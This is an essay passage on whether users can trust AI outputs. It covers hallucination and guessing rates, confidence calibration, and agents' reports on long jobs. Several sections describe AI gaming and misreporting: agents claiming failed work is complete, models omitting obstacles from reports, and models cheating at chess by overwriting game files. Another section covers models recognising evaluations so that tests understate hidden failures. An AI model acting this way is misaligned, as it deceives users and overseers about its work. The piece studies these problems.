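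One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal exists. A program could have confirmed that every experiment ran correctly without catching this mistake, because the mistake was in the conclusion.

Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers were judging work that competed with their own, and stronger models have come out since. But difficulty alone can't explain the failure. The Riemann hypothesis was far harder than either paper's problem, yet the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof of it that passed Lean's proof checker.

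### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Its test has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

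In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its smaller version, Sol.

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out all the questions it got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports each model's accuracy and a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Together, the published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

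| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Share right when it gives a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 87% |

When Fable can't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining, but it answers so many questions correctly that its answers are still right more often than Opus's. Carbon's answers are right even more often, though it leaves many more questions unanswered. A user who can easily check an answer may prefer Fable, while one who can't is probably better off with Carbon.

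Models guess partly because most tests reward it. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs training them, to attempt every question. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average, and guessing is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

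### Can a model learn to state its confidence?

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 90% therefore scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who picks among four options at random and always states 25% can expect to score 0.1875.

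Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. The only human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, which doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows that its confidence was badly off. The leading labs have since released newer models.

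A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that their stated confidence did not follow. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the signal and the stated confidence tended to point in opposite directions. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This adjustment requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

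Developers can also train stated confidence directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that models tend to stick to a narrow range of confidence levels, so training that rewards accurate confidence has few others to reinforce. Its method has a model attempt questions repeatedly, then uses the results to set better targets. Calibration improved across 16 benchmarks.

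This is fairly close to how AlphaFold learned pLDDT, since both methods compare outputs with known answers. But AlphaFold always estimates the same quantity for the same kind of object, while people ask language models questions unlike those in any benchmark. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model, cites evidence that models assess themselves less accurately on unfamiliar material. It also argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. The internal signals suggest that this second argument is too strong, but unfamiliar questions are still a problem.

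### Feedback on long jobs

A programmer who asks an agent for a small change can test it within minutes. On a longer job, the first feedback is often the agent's own report. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a count of 849 failed runs by agents using ten different models. In 641 of them (75.5%), the agent ended by reporting that the work was complete.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 jobs and always reports success when it does. At that rate, it also reports success in about 23 of the 30 jobs it fails. The message "complete" is then true about 76% of the time, hardly more than the 70% the user could have assumed without reading it.

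Early impressions can also be wrong. The same review describes tests in which experts judged research ideas from a language model to be more novel than ideas from researchers. Once experts had carried out the ideas, this advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the projects based on researchers' ideas higher. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, but the delay in finding out whether an idea is good comes from having to do the research, whichever model proposed it.

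Users also have little time to learn about any one version, whereas hurricane forecasters had a whole season to compare one model with actual storms. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%.

### No agreed measure of success

Hurricane forecasters measure track error in nautical miles, and everyone gets the same number. General-purpose AI has no such measure, even for a single fault like making things up. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later (Fortune, 2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Artificial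 Analysis gives a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it uses hard questions and counts only those the model failed to answer correctly, so its figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's. A user can't learn from either figure how often the model will be wrong in their own work.

Agreeing on a test would not solve the whole problem. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for. A high score may then be little evidence of how well a system handles messier work.

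Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and some users like the model.

### Why a general model might mislead its user

A chess engine uses its evaluation to choose moves, so it plays worse when the evaluation is wrong. Its developers therefore have a strong reason to make the evaluation accurate. Stockfish can badly misjudge a fortress, but hiding the error from users would not improve its results, because those don't depend on whether users believe the evaluation.

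Developers train general models partly on ratings from people or other models, and these can reward an answer for looking right. Agents may also reach a goal in ways nobody wanted. A chess engine can only search for better moves, but an agent with access to the computer can also alter the game's files. Fortune (2025) reported that the research group Palisade had language models play against the chess engine Stockfish, and some used Stockfish to find their own moves or overwrote the game's files. Of the models tested, which are now old, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to cheat, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when prompted.

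More recent models may leave problems out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The omissions don't prove an intention to deceive, since tidy reports may simply have received better ratings in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made a stronger claim in an interview quoted by Prospect, saying that AI systems have told users things the systems almost certainly knew were false.

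The distinction matters to users because it affects where errors occur. Honest mistakes are most common where the task is hard. A system that misleads people to get a good rating would do so mainly where they are unlikely to check, so its record on checked cases would make it look more reliable than it is.

Tests have a similar weakness if a model can recognise them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model hides a failure in 10% of real jobs, but recognises 80% of tests and reports honestly in those, the tests will show it hiding failures only 2% of the time. AlphaFold's developers don't have this worry, because AlphaFold can't tell test proteins from others and would gain nothing by doing so.

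### Deception Chess

In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong played *Deception Chess* to see what it is like to depend on stronger advisers who might be lying. In each game, a weak player faced a computer opponent and got advice from three better players in a text chat. The player didn't know which adviser was honest and which two were trying to make them lose.

In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. Alex won in two and a half hours. Afterwards, he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

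Alex had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the people. He played moves that at least one adviser recommended, took agreement among all three as a strong sign, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to come up with a good one.

His caution also led him to reject good advice. On move 30 the honest adviser suggested a pawn advance that would have led to a simple win, but everybody distrusted it. Lying didn't always work as intended. On move 21 a liar invented a danger to Alex's queen to talk him out of what all three advisers thought was the best move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake.

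In the second game, the player was new to chess, and he lost. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, and he lost his queen on the next move. Yet he judged his advisers better than Alex had. Afterwards he was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, and once he learned there were two liars, he correctly identified the other with 90% confidence.

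The second game also suggests why a larger gap in skill makes honest advice harder to recognise. The advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued about general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser.

Two games are very little evidence. In the first, the liars gave mostly good advice to build trust, and the computer opponent collapsed before they could make much use of that trust. In the second, the player was confused about chess notation and didn't know how many liars there were. The liars were also people with ordinary chess skills, so we can infer little from the games about what a much stronger AI system could do.

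### What optimists and sceptics disagree about

Miranda's optimism and Alex's experience both rest on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing it. In response to the two rejected papers, an optimist can argue that people should break open-ended work into parts and check each one. A proof checker can verify the mathematics, tests can check much of the code, and an independent team can repeat the experiments.

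The sceptics' best answer is that somebody still has to choose the parts and decide what they mean together. The reviewers criticised the agent's papers on both points, citing badly motivated experiments and conclusions that did not follow. Giving a person the final decision isn't enough either, since people in the pooled experiments usually made the results worse when the AI was better than they were at the task. Training an AI against known faults may not protect it from new ones, as happened with the repairs to KataGo.

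The optimists have the better case for tasks where a short specification captures what people want, and the range of such tasks is growing as AI systems get better at writing proofs. The sceptics have the better case so far for open-ended work, though new models could change this quickly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with improved models.

They expect AI to keep improving quickly and don't conclude that people should avoid it. They favour a wide range of defences and consider resilience, the ability to withstand failures, the most neglected. For example, a company could let an agent work only on a copy of its database, so that a mistake nobody noticed in time can still be undone.
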